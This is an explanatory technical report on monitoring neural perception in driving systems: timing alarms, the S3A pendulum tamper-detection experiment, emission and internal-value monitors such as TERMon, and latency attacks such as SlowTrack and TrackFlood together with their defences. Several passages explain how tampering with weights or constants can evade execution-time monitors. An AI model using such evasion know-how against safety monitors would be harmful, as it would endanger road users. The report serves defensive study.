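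This example is hypothetical and is not Tesla's account of the fault. A car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second. The software assumes that its images are 50 ms apart, but two successive images are 150 ms apart. The gap shrinks by 0.75 metres in that time. The software divides this by 0.05 seconds and gets a closing speed of 15 metres per second instead of 5. Its estimate of the time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) is then 2 seconds instead of 6. An emergency-braking system set to act at 2.5 seconds would brake, even though both distance measurements were correct.

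If the real interval is *k* times the assumed one, the calculated closing speed is *k* times the true one. The error can also make another vehicle seem to reverse. If the software calculates that vehicle's road speed by subtracting the closing speed from the car's own speed *v*, it gets *v* − *kc*, where *c* is the true closing speed. For a car approaching a parked vehicle at 20 metres per second, *v* and *c* are both 20. With *k* = 3, the parked vehicle appears to be coming towards the car at 40 metres per second.

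A wrong interval would not explain braking behind a car that was keeping exactly the same distance, because *c* is then zero and the interval has no effect. Processing images in the wrong order could cause a false alarm when the car ahead is pulling away, because the gap would seem to shrink. A learned network doesn't perform this division explicitly, and it may respond to unevenly timed images in ways that no simple formula predicts.

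*The Interstate-24 3D Dataset* (2023), a collection of motorway recordings for testing vehicle tracking, documents cameras that skipped images or sent the same one twice. In the example, a repeated image would give a closing speed of zero, and the next new image would contain two intervals' worth of movement and give 10 metres per second. The first error could delay necessary braking, and the second could cause unnecessary braking.

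Smoothing reduces such errors because each new reading only partly changes the estimate. If each new reading counts for 20 per cent of the estimate, a single false reading of 15 metres per second raises an estimate of 5 to only 7. Three consecutive false readings raise it to nearly 10. Smoothing therefore hides only brief irregularities, and it delays the response when the car ahead really does brake.

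A better remedy is to measure the interval. *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021), a survey of camera-based methods, describes software that either timestamps each measurement or relies on a known frame rate. With timestamps, the software in the example would divide 0.75 metres by 0.15 seconds and get the correct 5 metres per second. But the timestamps must be precise. The motorway cameras reported time in steps of 10 ms, so a 50 ms interval could appear as 40 or 60 ms, making the calculated speed 25 per cent too high or 17 per cent too low.

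Learned networks can use timestamps too. *StreamLTS* (2024) presents a network that detects vehicles by combining laser scans from several sources. When its developers replaced the exact time of each laser point with one time for the whole scan, they concluded that inaccurate times might mislead the network. The effect was smaller on one of the two datasets. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds a module designed to process past information that arrives at irregular intervals. Neither paper tested Tesla's networks, so they support the general mechanism but not a diagnosis of the recall.

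### What a monitor would have needed to measure

The most natural reading of the filing is that lost communication between the chips caused both the timing and output failures. If so, a timing alarm could also have warned of wrong outputs. It could not serve that purpose if an attacker slowed a network but left its answers correct.

Tesla mentions no onboard timing alarm, and the first reports in its chronology came from customers. In the recall form's field for possible warnings, Tesla listed only the chime and message that accompany the false braking. The cars may still have had a timing monitor, but if one detected the fault, it did not prevent the braking.

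Press reports that some driver-assistance functions were unavailable are one possible sign of a monitor. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla rolls back FSD Beta V10.3 after early issues discovered by testers* describes cars in which neither Full Self-Driving nor basic Autopilot would engage, and Digital Trends' *Tesla pulls latest Full Self-Driving beta less than a day after release* mentions that the Autosteer option disappeared. A health check may have blocked these functions, or the bug itself may have disabled them. If a health check did block them, it did not also block emergency braking.

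A monitor that counts outputs per second, as AUTOSAR's alive supervision does, could have missed the irregularity. If the intervals alternated between 20 and 80 ms, the average would still be 50 ms. But software that assumed 50 ms throughout would calculate closing speeds that alternated between 2 and 8 metres per second when the true speed was 5. To detect this, a monitor would have to check each interval against a minimum and a maximum.

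Even that test can fail if it measures only when outputs appear. A network might publish an output every 50 ms while the images in its memory are unevenly spaced, because some were lost on the way from the other chip. The monitor would have to check the capture times of the images the network used. openpilot applies a version of this check when it withholds outputs after a dropped image.

A behaviour monitor could have caught some of the errors without timing information. In the worked example, the closing speed jumps from 5 to 15 metres per second within one assumed cycle of 50 ms, an acceleration of 200 metres per second squared. Hard braking on a dry road reaches about 10 metres per second squared. A limit on acceleration would reject the new value, but it would not help with a newly detected vehicle, because the software has no earlier speed to compare.

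The fault arose as the car woke up. If inference became irregular immediately, a monitor could have detected it and restarted the chip while the car was still parked, when the time available for switching is practically unlimited. Tesla does not state how soon the irregularity began, so a check during the drive might also have been needed.

### When the faulty component is a safety function

The error reached the emergency braking, which is supposed to protect the car when the driver or the driver-assistance system fails. According to NHTSA, emergency braking monitors the road whether or not driver assistance is on. Ending driver assistance and returning control to the driver, as openpilot does after a serious fault, would therefore not have stopped the false braking. A fallback controller in a Simplex architecture would have had the same weakness if it relied on the same velocity estimates.

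A second chip does not solve this problem by itself. In an account of a 2019 presentation, Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, reported that Tesla described its two-chip driving computer as enabling "full redundancy". The chips in the recall are probably the same two. Redundancy would have helped only if both chips had calculated the velocities independently and a trusted component had compared the results. Tesla's reference to networks that operate on one chip suggests that the chips were doing different work, though the filing does not confirm this.

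Radar could have provided an independent check, because it measures closing speed from the frequency shift of an echo and doesn't need to compare two images. Tesla was switching from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, and it does not state whether any of the recalled cars still used radar for emergency braking. At its presentation that year, the company showed speed estimates from its video network that matched radar's. This is evidence that the network is accurate in normal operation, but it does not show how the network performs when its timing is disturbed.

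Switching off emergency braking stopped it from braking falsely, but also removed its protection against real obstacles, which the driver may not expect. Tesla identified a collision from behind as the main risk of false braking. If two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake equally hard, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs a gap of at least 30 metres. A driver only 20 metres behind will hit the car in front if it brakes to a stop.

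A temporary shutdown seems a reasonable choice for a fault that Tesla could correct within about a day. A timing monitor in each car could have limited the suspension of emergency braking to periods when that car's networks were running irregularly, and informed the driver during those periods. If it had detected the irregularity in time, it would also have acted before the first false braking instead of after customers had complained.

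## Execution time as a sign of tampering: the S3A pendulum experiment

In Tesla's recall, one broken connection probably caused both the irregular timing and the false velocities. Similarly, tampering that corrupts a controller's output can also change its timing, because the code an attacker adds takes time to run. The Secure System Simplex Architecture (S3A), built by Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012), uses execution time to detect tampering. A trusted chip measures how long the control program runs in each cycle, and a safety controller takes over if the time falls outside its normal range.

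Mohan and colleagues designed S3A in response to Stuxnet, a computer worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers. In one sequence, Stuxnet ran a motor at 1,410 Hz, then 2 Hz, then 1,604 Hz, although the motor's normal range was 807 to 1,210 Hz, while the operators' screens showed nothing unusual. They wanted to detect such code once it ran rather than keep it out, and they wanted the machine to stay safe even if the attacker had full control of the main computer.

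### A trusted chip between computer and pendulum

The S3A experiment tested the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod standing on a cart that a motor moves along a track. The controller has to keep the rod upright and the cart near the middle of the track. The controller ran every 20 milliseconds, and each run took about 5 microseconds (µs).

The high-performance controller ran on an ordinary desktop processor under Linux. The safety controller, the decision module and the timing monitor ran on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits. The researchers connected the sensors and the motor to the FPGA rather than to the computer, so hostile software there could only propose a motor command. Unlike openpilot's panda, the FPGA also had its own controller.

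The computer sent the FPGA a short message when the control program started and another when it finished. A circuit on the FPGA compared the time between them with a minimum and a maximum. The minimum matters because an attacker might replace the program with a shorter one. For the rest of the cycle, the processor core ran an idle program that also had to send messages at set intervals. Without that check, an attacker could let the control program finish on time and use the remaining 19.99 ms for something else. Another timer checked the time between successive starts of the control program. Each message took about 50 nanoseconds of processor time.

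The decision module switched to the safety controller if either the execution time or the pendulum's physical state, based on the cart's position and the rod's angle, went outside its limits. An attacker who imitated the timing perfectly would therefore still lose control when the pendulum came too close to falling.

### Building the profile

To find the normal range of execution times, Mohan and colleagues ran the control program up to a million times in a loop and subtracted the time taken by the measurement itself. They reduced interference from other activity on the computer by disabling interrupts, reserving one processor core for the controller, and switching off the neighbouring core because the two shared a cache (a small, fast memory).

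In a series of 100,000 runs, the first few took around 17,000 processor cycles because the cache did not yet hold the program's data. Most later runs took between 13,070 and 14,660 cycles, a range of 1,590 cycles, or 0.6 µs.

Execution time varied even on this quiet machine without any tampering. The processor chose at random which data to remove from its full cache, and background tasks occasionally displaced some of the controller's data, which added 500 to 900 cycles. This effect disappeared on another processor with a more orderly replacement rule. A few runs took much longer because messages between the computer and the FPGA had to wait for other traffic on a shared connection. These long runs disappeared when the researchers removed the messages.

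The shared connection also added about 0.6 µs of variation to the times the FPGA measured, so the researchers set the limits at 4.6 and 5.7 µs for a program that took between 4.8 and 5.4 µs.

### Loops and a toppling pendulum

As a stand-in for malicious code, Mohan and colleagues inserted a loop of arithmetic into the control program and let it repeat up to 1, 10 or 100 times. Even the shortest loop pushed the execution time out of the 0.6 µs band. The monitor does not have to wait for the program to finish, so it can raise the alarm 5.7 µs after the start. (The paper's abstract gives a detection time of 0.6 µs, but in the evaluation that figure is the size of the change.)

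For comparison, the researchers had the controller apply the maximum voltage in the direction that would topple the pendulum fastest. A decision module that checked only the pendulum's state took five control cycles, or 100 ms, to detect the attack. The results table gives 10 ms, but five cycles at 50 cycles per second take 100 ms, and only 100 ms is consistent with the researchers' claim that the timing monitor was more than four orders of magnitude faster.

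That ratio overstates the practical advantage, because a pendulum hardly moves in a millisecond, let alone in 5.7 µs. The timing alarm is useful because it can come before the altered program's first command reaches the motor. Without the alarm, the attacker controlled the motor for five cycles. Those five cycles need not be dangerous if the pendulum is still in the safety controller's recoverable set afterwards.

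The experiment tested the timing monitor with inserted loops and the pendulum check with an extreme voltage. An attacker who changed only a constant in the program, such as the strength of its response to a tilt, would leave the execution time unchanged, so only the pendulum check could detect the attack.

The monitor also misses some changes of 0.6 µs. A run that normally takes 4.8 µs could take 0.8 µs longer and still finish within the 5.7 µs limit. That is time for about 2,100 processor cycles of extra code, which is not much but may be enough to alter a command.

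Mohan and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. At 50 runs a second, their 100,000 runs correspond to 33 minutes of operation, and several took far longer than the normal band allows. If the limits had been strictly applied, each of those runs would have caused a false alarm, as would the first runs after a start, which take about 6.4 µs. The researchers expect a proper real-time computer to avoid the long delays, which is plausible for a dedicated industrial controller.

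### The same test on a neural network

S3A depends on several properties of simple control software. The program runs at fixed intervals, has few branches and no loops of unknown length, and does not request more memory while running. Engineers rarely update it, and never remotely. An unusual execution time therefore has few possible causes other than tampering.

An ordinary neural network easily meets the condition on loops and branches, which makes tampering with its weights hard to detect from execution time. A fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs performs a million multiplications, whatever its weights are. An attacker could replace all the weights with others that make the network fail to detect lorries, and the number of multiplications would stay the same. This is equivalent to changing the constants in the pendulum program without changing its code.

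Ding, Gongye and colleagues (2023) report a measurement in *EMShepherd* that supports the same conclusion, though it concerns changed inputs rather than changed weights. They recorded the electromagnetic emissions of a chip running an image classifier. Different images changed the strength of the signal, but the number of separate bursts of computation was always the same.

Some tampering can, however, change execution time. Some accelerators skip multiplications by zero, so a change in the number of zeros can change the time. Altered weights can also change the number of detections, and therefore the post-processing time. A timing monitor could also detect that someone had substituted a network of a different size or started another program on the same processor.

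The second requirement, a quiet computer, is harder to meet. Suppose a network takes 25 ms on average and the monitor accepts times within three standard deviations of that average. Liu and colleagues measured a variation of 2 per cent for YOLOv3 running alone, which would make the accepted range 3 ms wide. That is a smaller share of the running time than S3A's range, but the pendulum computer's processor could complete 8 million cycles in 3 ms, compared with about 2,900 in S3A's 1.1 µs. When a second network shared the board, they measured a variation of 15 per cent, which would widen the range to 22.5 ms and exclude hardly any times.

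Memory use is also less predictable. Detection software builds lists whose length depends on the scene. Libraries for graphics processors often time several versions of a layer at startup to choose which one to use, so a restart can change the normal execution time even if nobody has changed the network.

Driver-assistance companies also update their networks often and remotely, so engineers would have to measure a new timing profile for each release and each type of hardware, under realistic load and at different temperatures. If they measured a profile on a release with a timing fault, the monitor would treat the fault as normal.

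A timing alarm loses precision when competition for the processor makes good outputs late, and it loses sensitivity when altered weights produce bad outputs on time. S3A avoided the first problem by controlling the computer, and relied on the physical check to catch bad outputs that arrived on time.

### Power, emissions and processor events

Attackers have long used physical signals to learn about neural networks. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) covers leaks through timing, memory access, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions, and describes how attackers reconstructed a network's structure by observing a shared cache. Some of these signals depend on the values being computed as well as the sequence of operations, so a monitor that uses them can detect changes that don't affect the running time.

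Researchers have mostly tried this on adversarial inputs, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. Ding and colleagues placed a probe next to the accelerator and gave their detector only the emissions and the class that the network had chosen. The detector works in four steps:

1. It divides the recording into the bursts of computation and keeps the frequencies around the chip's operating frequency of 150 MHz.
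2. For each burst, a small network guesses the class of the image from the emissions alone.
3. A second model, trained on unaltered images of the class that the main network reported, tries to reconstruct the whole set of guesses.
4. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, the detector rejects the output.

If an attacker alters a picture of a sandal so that the network classifies it as trousers, the emissions will probably differ from those that real trousers produce. The detector needs only a pattern that differs from the usual one for the reported class, so guesses of the class from individual bursts can be poor. With ten classes of clothing, most bursts gave between 23 and 70 per cent correct guesses, and some gave only 10 per cent, the same as chance.

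On the clothing images, Ding and colleagues report that the detector caught over 90 per cent of adversarial inputs for all five attacks, and 100 per cent for most of them, with a false-alarm rate below 10 per cent. That is a respectable result for a detector with no access to the image or the inside of the network. For a driving network with 20 outputs a second, however, a false-alarm rate just under 10 per cent would mean almost two false alarms every second. The recordings also came from an oscilloscope beside a small accelerator, and a moving car with many other electrical devices would be much noisier.

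Hardware performance counters are built into the processor, so they need no probe. They count events such as completed instructions and cache misses. In *Can Hardware Performance Counters Detect Adversarial Inputs?*, Derasari, Koppineedi and Venkataramani (2020) considered using them to detect such inputs, and *AdvHunter* (2024) does so when only the network's final label is available. Counters can distinguish two runs that take equally long but use memory differently. However, other programs competing for the cache change the number of cache misses, just as they change execution time.

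*DetectX* (2021) uses a more direct signal, the electric current in analogue accelerators. These chips represent each weight as a conductance and each input as a voltage. The current through a connection is the product of the two, and the currents add up to the layer's weighted sum. The total current therefore depends on the weights and inputs, and a circuit can, without a second neural network, compare it with the total for normal inputs.

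### TERMon and corrupted weights

S3A was designed to detect a program that stays altered, whereas an adversarial input may last for only a single image. The closest equivalent in a neural network is a corrupted weight, which affects every output until someone reloads the network. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) presents a monitor for such lasting changes, but it monitors behaviour and does not measure time.

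TERMon checks eight numbers for each output: the mean and spread of the input values, three summaries of the activity inside the network, and three measures of the network's confidence in its answer. The designers record the normal range of each number for each class the network can report. The monitor flags an output if any of the eight numbers is outside its range, and raises an alarm when it has flagged two of the last three outputs.

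The designers tested it on a small image classifier by flipping random bits in the stored weights. The harm depends on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping one of the last bits barely changes a weight, but flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.05 into about 1.7 × 10³⁷. The network still performs the same multiplications, so its running time should hardly change, but the huge value can show up immediately in the network's internal activity.

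Of 18 corrupted versions of the network, eight were practically as accurate as the original, and TERMon flagged about 1 per cent of their outputs, the same as for the intact network. The other ten lost 49.6 to 73.7 percentage points of accuracy, and TERMon flagged 66.5 to 100 per cent of their outputs, averaging 88.1 per cent. The 18 versions came from only three series of accumulating bit flips, so that average reflects only a few separate faults. Attackers who choose their bits carefully might do damage without producing such extreme values.

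Sateesan and Dushku acknowledge that the same eight numbers are little help in detecting bad inputs. The table gives rates per output, except for S3A. PGD and FGSM are standard ways of making adversarial images; PGD uses many small steps and FGSM uses a single step.

| Monitor | Target | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3A, execution time | Inserted loops | All three loop sizes | No rate reported |
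| Ding and colleagues, emissions | Adversarial images | Over 90% | Under 10% |
| TERMon, internal values | Harmful weight changes (32-bit) | 66.5–100% | 1.03% |
| TERMon, internal values | Adversarial images (PGD) | 16.1% | 1.03% |
| TERMon, internal values | Adversarial images (FGSM) | 1.3% | 1.03% |
| TERMon, internal values | Unfamiliar images (house numbers) | 13.6% | 1.03% |

The emissions detector is not necessarily better than TERMon at finding adversarial images, because the two were tested on different networks and images and had very different false-alarm rates. Sateesan and Dushku show how much the false-alarm rate can matter. One of their eight numbers, the uncertainty of the network's answer, separated familiar from unfamiliar images fairly well by a common overall measure (0.836, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it detected only 2.8 per cent of the unfamiliar images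 when false alarms were limited to 1 per cent.

A false-flag rate of even 1 per cent is too high if every flag counts as an alarm. The two-of-three rule would still give a network with 20 outputs a second about 15 false alarms an hour, if false flags are independent. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that requiring four flags among six outputs would reduce this to one in 9.2 million outputs, or about one every 128 hours. This stricter rule would detect the harmful corruption that is hardest to detect within twelve outputs, or 0.6 seconds, 93.6 per cent of the time. But false flags, like late outputs, probably come in runs, because successive camera images are similar.

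The decision circuit takes two clock cycles, about 15 nanoseconds, but in the prototype an ordinary processor still runs the network and calculates the eight numbers. If that processor stalls, TERMon receives nothing to check, so a system with this monitor would still need a watchdog for missing outputs.

Sateesan and Dushku describe methods that check only whether the weights have been altered, but do so more directly than measuring execution time. These methods calculate checksums or hashes of the weights during operation and compare them with stored originals. They can find a changed weight before it does any damage, regardless of how busy the processor is. However, they also react to harmless changes, which is a drawback where reloading the network takes substantial resources, as on a satellite.

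TERMon's prototype can send its alarm directly to an external safety controller, which could take over as soon as the outputs become abnormal. Giving control back merely because the next few outputs look normal would be risky, since TERMon failed to flag a third of the outputs in the least conspicuous harmful case. The decision module should wait until the system has reloaded the weights and confirmed their checksum.

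## Latency attacks on driving perception: when timing and correctness come apart

Execution-time profiles and checksums detect changes to a program. But a camera image can slow a perception system without changing its code or weights, because some of the software around the network has more work to do when the network reports more objects. In a latency attack, an attacker alters an input to exploit this. Some researchers who run these attacks measure both the delay and the damage to the detections, which provides useful evidence on whether lateness is a sign of bad output.

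### Where the scene sets the running time

A detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for the same car. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the next remaining box. In the worst case it compares every box with every other, so *n* boxes need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 4,950 for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000.

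After detection, the tracker predicts where the objects it already knows have moved in each frame, compares every prediction with every new detection, and pairs them up. In *SlowTrack*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) identify the number of tracked objects as the weak point. Detectors usually limit how many boxes they pass on per frame, but the tracker's list can grow beyond that limit because it keeps lost objects for a set number of frames, 30 in one common configuration, so that a car passing behind a lorry keeps its identity. If a detector may pass on 300 boxes per frame and none of them matches an earlier one, the list can approach 30 × 300 = 9,000 objects.

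How much a slow stage delays the whole system depends on its normal share of the running time. The survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, gives a simple formula for stages that run one after another. If a stage normally takes a fraction *f* of the total and becomes *A* times slower, the total grows by a factor of

1 + *f*(*A* − 1)

In the example car, inference takes 25 ms and has 35 ms available. Suppose tracking accounts for 2 of the 25 ms, so *f* is 0.08. If tracking becomes five times slower, the total rises to 33 ms, which is still within the deadline. Inference misses the deadline only when tracking becomes more than six times slower. A timing monitor that checks only the final deadline would therefore not detect a fivefold slowdown, but one that times each stage would.

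### Extra boxes and a 30 ms budget

Phantom Sponges, an attack that Shapira and colleagues published in 2023, adds many false boxes to a detector's results for an image while preserving the original detections, so the clean-up step has far more to process. According to the survey, a later variant raised the clean-up time of a small YOLOv5 detector by up to 550 per cent.

The late output is correct only in a limited sense, because any false box that survives the clean-up marks an object that isn't there, and a car might brake for it. A test that checked only whether the detector still found the real objects would miss this error.

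Groundswell, a 2026 attack of the same kind, shows how delay and damage can grow together. Its developers timed it on desktop graphics cards, and Gu and colleagues took these figures from the paper's tables:

| Setting | Boxes entering the clean-up | Total time | Original detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 101 | 15.2 ms | All |
| Stealthy | About 13,000 | 24.0 ms | 64% |
| Aggressive | About 19,000 | 41.4 ms | 18% |

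In the aggressive setting, the number of boxes rose about 188-fold, but the total time rose only 2.7-fold. Groundswell uses a 30 ms budget for highly automated driving. The aggressive setting exceeded that budget, while the stealthy setting stayed within it despite losing more than a third of the original detections. A monitor with a 20 ms limit would have caught both, provided that ordinary frames rarely take that long. The 30 ms budget is a choice, since the industry's levels of driving automation do not prescribe a deadline for perception.

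In 2025, Monteuuis and colleagues re-tested Phantom Sponges and three similar attacks and doubted their practical importance. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes, and the disturbances designed to work on any image failed when the dataset changed. The researchers also timed the clean-up step on seven hardware platforms, using artificial numbers of boxes. They concluded that no attack could produce enough boxes to exceed a budget of 100 to 500 ms on a graphics processor. On a central processor, the time depended on how many boxes the detector could propose. It could reach two seconds with YOLOv5, which can propose up to 25,000 boxes, but stayed below half a second with YOLOv8, which can propose up to 8,000.

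These results are compatible with Groundswell's, because 41.4 ms exceeds a 30 ms budget but is far below 100 ms. However, they suggest that the clean-up step alone poses little risk to a car with a fast graphics processor and a long deadline.

Corrupted weights can overload the same step. The survey cites an experiment in which flipping 31 bits delayed detection by as much as 71.6 ms, making it about 20 times slower.

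### Seconds of delay in the tracker

Attacks on tracking can cause much longer delays. SlowTrack slowed the tracking stage of four camera-based systems by a factor of 454 on average, and the complete systems by a factor of 28. By the formula above, tracking would normally have taken about 6 per cent of the total time, though this is a rough estimate because both figures are averages over different systems.

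A separate test on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots and vehicles, measured accuracy as well as timing. SlowTrack increased the average number of tracked objects from 20.5 to 1,678, and tracking time from 3.27 to 139.90 ms. The tracker's accuracy score, which penalises missed objects, false objects and confused identities, fell from 57.19 to 1.08.

Ma and colleagues tested whether such delays cause crashes by running SlowTrack against Baidu's Apollo driving software in two simulated traffic scenarios. Their abstract gives a crash rate of about 95 per cent, while their introduction gives 70 per cent. Both give about 30 per cent for earlier attacks, so SlowTrack clearly caused more crashes, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

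In *SlowPerception*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a projector to cast patterns into the scene instead of altering image files. They first simulated the projection on two sets of driving images, using a YOLOv5 detector with three trackers on three computers. The average delay was 8.26 seconds, 223 times the normal delay. Tracking accounted for 99.6 per cent of it, and the clean-up step for about 0.02 seconds. The tracker held about 2,700 objects instead of 26. With a real projector and camera, the average delay was 2.5 seconds, during which a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 50 metres.

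In driving simulations, SlowPerception caused collisions or failures to obey stop signs in 97 per cent of cases on average. The survey calls this a collision rate, although it also includes the stop-sign failures. Earlier attacks, including SlowTrack, scored zero in the same comparison. SlowTrack had caused most cars to crash in its own tests, but it was not well suited to the projected patterns used in the comparison.

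Delays of this length are easy to detect. A deadline monitor on the example car would raise an alarm in the first cycle without an output, more than two seconds before the delayed result arrived. The crash rates therefore depend heavily on what the simulated car did when perception was late. As Gu and colleagues point out, if a fallback brought the car safely to a stop, the same delay would interrupt the journey instead of causing a collision.

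A timing monitor could also detect SlowPerception better than a simple check of the output. The tracker held thousands of false objects internally, but reported far fewer of them than under earlier attacks. Ma and colleagues argue that reporting many false objects might make a car stop before it crashes. A behaviour monitor that counted only reported objects could miss the problem, while the delay would be obvious to a timing monitor.

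### Detectors without duplicate removal

Newer detectors, such as YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, learn to propose one box per object and need no separate step to remove duplicates. They always evaluate the same number of candidate boxes, 8,400 or 300 depending on the design, so their running time hardly depends on the scene.

In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether this removes the problem. They ran all three detectors on a Jetson AGX Orin with street recordings from KITTI, a standard driving dataset, and a deadline of 33 ms per frame. The detectors' own running time under attack stayed within 1 per cent of normal, but the tracker had more work because it received more detections.

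The size of the effect depended on how much the attacker could alter the image. In the setting the researchers consider realistic, each pixel's colour values could change by at most 8 of 255 levels. A stress test allowed changes of up to 32 levels. The table shows the results for the smallest YOLOv10 model, and its times cover detection and tracking together. BoT-SORT has an optional step that corrects for camera movement.

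| Tracker | Slowdown, 8 levels | Missed deadlines | Slowdown, 32 levels | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 1.47× | 0% | 6.90× | 62% |
| OC-SORT | 2.11× | 0% | 13.54× | 100% |
| DeepOCSORT | 2.12× | 0% | 13.15× | 100% |
| BoT-SORT, no motion correction | 1.57× | 0% | 8.21× | 95% |
| BoT-SORT with motion correction | 1.14× | 12% | 3.30× | 100% |

In the realistic setting, four of the five configurations missed no deadline, but their margins differed. The slowest 1 per cent of frames took at least 10 ms with ByteTrack and 26 ms with OC-SORT, and neither figure includes the time to prepare the image or decode the detector's output. If those steps took more than 7 ms, OC-SORT would also miss some deadlines.

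A deadline alarm gives an operator little information about attacks on BoT-SORT with motion correction, because the correction takes a long time whether or not anyone is attacking. With the RT-DETR detector, this tracker missed the deadline in 70 per cent of frames when the image changed by at most 4 levels, even though changes that small barely affected the typical running time. When the limit was 8 levels, it missed the deadline in 85 per cent of frames.

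Outputs that arrived on time may still have been wrong. In a separate run at 8 levels, the average number of detections per frame rose from 5.9 to 14.2 for YOLOv10 and from 22.8 to 65.4 for RT-DETR. Gu and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but the scenes were the same, so most of the additional objects were probably false. In one street scene, the additional objects included chairs, umbrellas and a dining table. A simple behaviour monitor could reject implausible objects, such as a dining table on a motorway, without measuring timing, but an attacker might then aim for false cars.

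Timing can also remain abnormal after the input recovers. The tracker retains false objects, which continue to use processor time, for up to 30 frames, or 1.5 seconds at 20 frames a second. During that period, an output may again describe the real objects correctly but still arrive late. A decision module that returned control as soon as the images looked normal would do so while the tracker was still overloaded.

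An attacker can make the perception system detect more objects than it did in any road test, so the longest tracking time measured in those tests is a poor basis for a deadline.

### What a cap discards

The most direct defence is to limit how many objects a stage may process, but the limit has to apply before the expensive step. A widely used YOLO package limits the number of detections, normally to 300. Monteuuis and colleagues lowered this limit to 10, which cut the number of output boxes under attack from between 152 and 300 to between 6 and 8. However, the package applies the limit after the clean-up, so the clean-up itself took no less work. The setting protects only the stages that follow, and in a busy street a limit of 10 would discard real cars and pedestrians.

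Gu and colleagues measured this trade-off by placing a cap between the detector and the tracker. The slowdown factors cover detection and tracking combined, in the realistic setting with ByteTrack.

| Detector | Most detections admitted per frame | Slowdown under attack | Detections kept without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | No cap | 1.08× | 100% |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 1.06× | 70% |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 1.01× | 42% |
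| YOLO26 | No cap | 1.17× | 100% |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 1.10× | 95% |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 1.03× | 67% |

The cap of ten seems a poor choice for RT-DETR. It discards 58 per cent of detections in normal driving to prevent an 8 per cent slowdown that caused no missed deadlines. A cap makes more sense if engineers set it above the number of objects in nearly all real scenes and use it to prevent extreme delays. Even then, the false objects may have higher confidence than the real ones and displace them.

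A per-frame cap also does not stop objects from accumulating over time. TrackShield, a defence by some of the same researchers, therefore limits the number of objects inside the tracker. Against SlowTrack, this limit alone reduced tracking time from 139.90 to 12.62 ms. With rules that remove probable false objects, it reduced tracking time to 6.27 ms and the share of frames that took longer than 50 ms from 100 to 0.7 per cent, but it did not restore the tracker's accuracy. In another tracker, an appearance-matching step ran before the cap and still took almost 11 seconds.

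TrackShield thus made late, wrong outputs arrive on time without making them correct. This lets the rest of the control loop keep to its schedule, but it also removes the delay that a timing monitor would have detected. A system with caps should therefore report every time it reaches one, and the decision module should treat that report as a warning in itself. A system should also report when a time limit aborts unfinished work, since an empty list of objects delivered on time can look like an empty road.

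Other defences act on the image or on the detector's training. In one experiment on a smaller Jetson computer, training the detector to resist false objects raised its speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second. JPEG compression removed most of the false boxes in several tests by Monteuuis and colleagues. Neither result shows that the defence would hold against an attacker who knew about it. In a related experiment on networks that send difficult images to a remote server, attackers who accounted for such image filters defeated all twelve that the researchers tried.

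### Evidence for each cell

The attacks supply examples for the two-by-two table of timing and quality introduced earlier, along with some ordinary failures.

| | Good for its input | Bad for its input |
|---|---|---|
| **On time** | Normal operation | Ordinary misclassification; most unfamiliar inputs; Groundswell's stealthy setting; probably TrackFlood's realistic setting |
| **Late** | Delay from other programs; crowded scenes; Phantom Sponges, if false boxes do not count as errors | SlowTrack; Groundswell's aggressive setting |

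The most important case for safety is a wrong output that arrives on time, and this can happen without an attacker. An ordinary network takes as long to mistake a lorry for a bridge as to recognise it correctly. An image of something the network has never seen also takes the same time, unless it changes the number of bounding boxes. Even then, the system may run faster, as it did in artificial rain.

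Correct outputs can also arrive late. At a crowded junction, the tracker may take longer because the detector has correctly found all the objects it must follow. DeSparsify, an attack on networks that normally skip unimportant parts of an image, increases computation by 44 to 100 per cent while preserving the original answer. Whether that answer misses a deadline depends on the hardware and the time available.

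In some attacks, the same input makes the output both late and wrong. Researchers chose these inputs because they cause delays, so the attacks cannot be used to estimate how often late outputs are also wrong in ordinary driving, or how useful a timing alarm would be there.

### A million frames

Suppose a perception system processes a million frames and produces bad output for 1,000, of which 50 are late. Another 2,000 frames are late for harmless reasons, and their output is good. An alarm that flags every late frame would catch 50 of the 1,000 bad frames and also flag 2,000 good ones.

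| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On time** | 997,000 | 950 | 997,950 |
| **Late** | 2,000 | 50 | 2,050 |
| **Total** | 999,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The alarm catches 50 of the 1,000 bad frames, a sensitivity of 5 per cent. It goes off 2,050 times in total, so its precision is 2.4 per cent.

A late frame has a 2.4 per cent chance of being bad, about 24 times the average of 0.1 per cent. Reporting only that ratio could make the alarm seem more useful than it is, because the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of a bad frame only from 0.1 to 0.095 per cent.

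At 20 frames a second, a million frames last just under 14 hours. The alarm would go off about every 24 seconds on average, and 40 of every 41 alarms would be for a good frame. If the engineers removed all harmless delays, precision would rise to 100 per cent, but sensitivity would stay at 5 per cent because the other 950 bad frames arrive on time.

The figures also depend on how common attacks are. Suppose the same drive includes a ten-second attack that makes 200 more frames both late and bad. Sensitivity rises to 250 out of 1,200, or 21 per cent, and precision to 250 out of 2,250, or 11 per cent, although the network and the monitor have not changed. Precision measured in a laboratory where half the inputs are attacks therefore does not apply to a road where almost none are.

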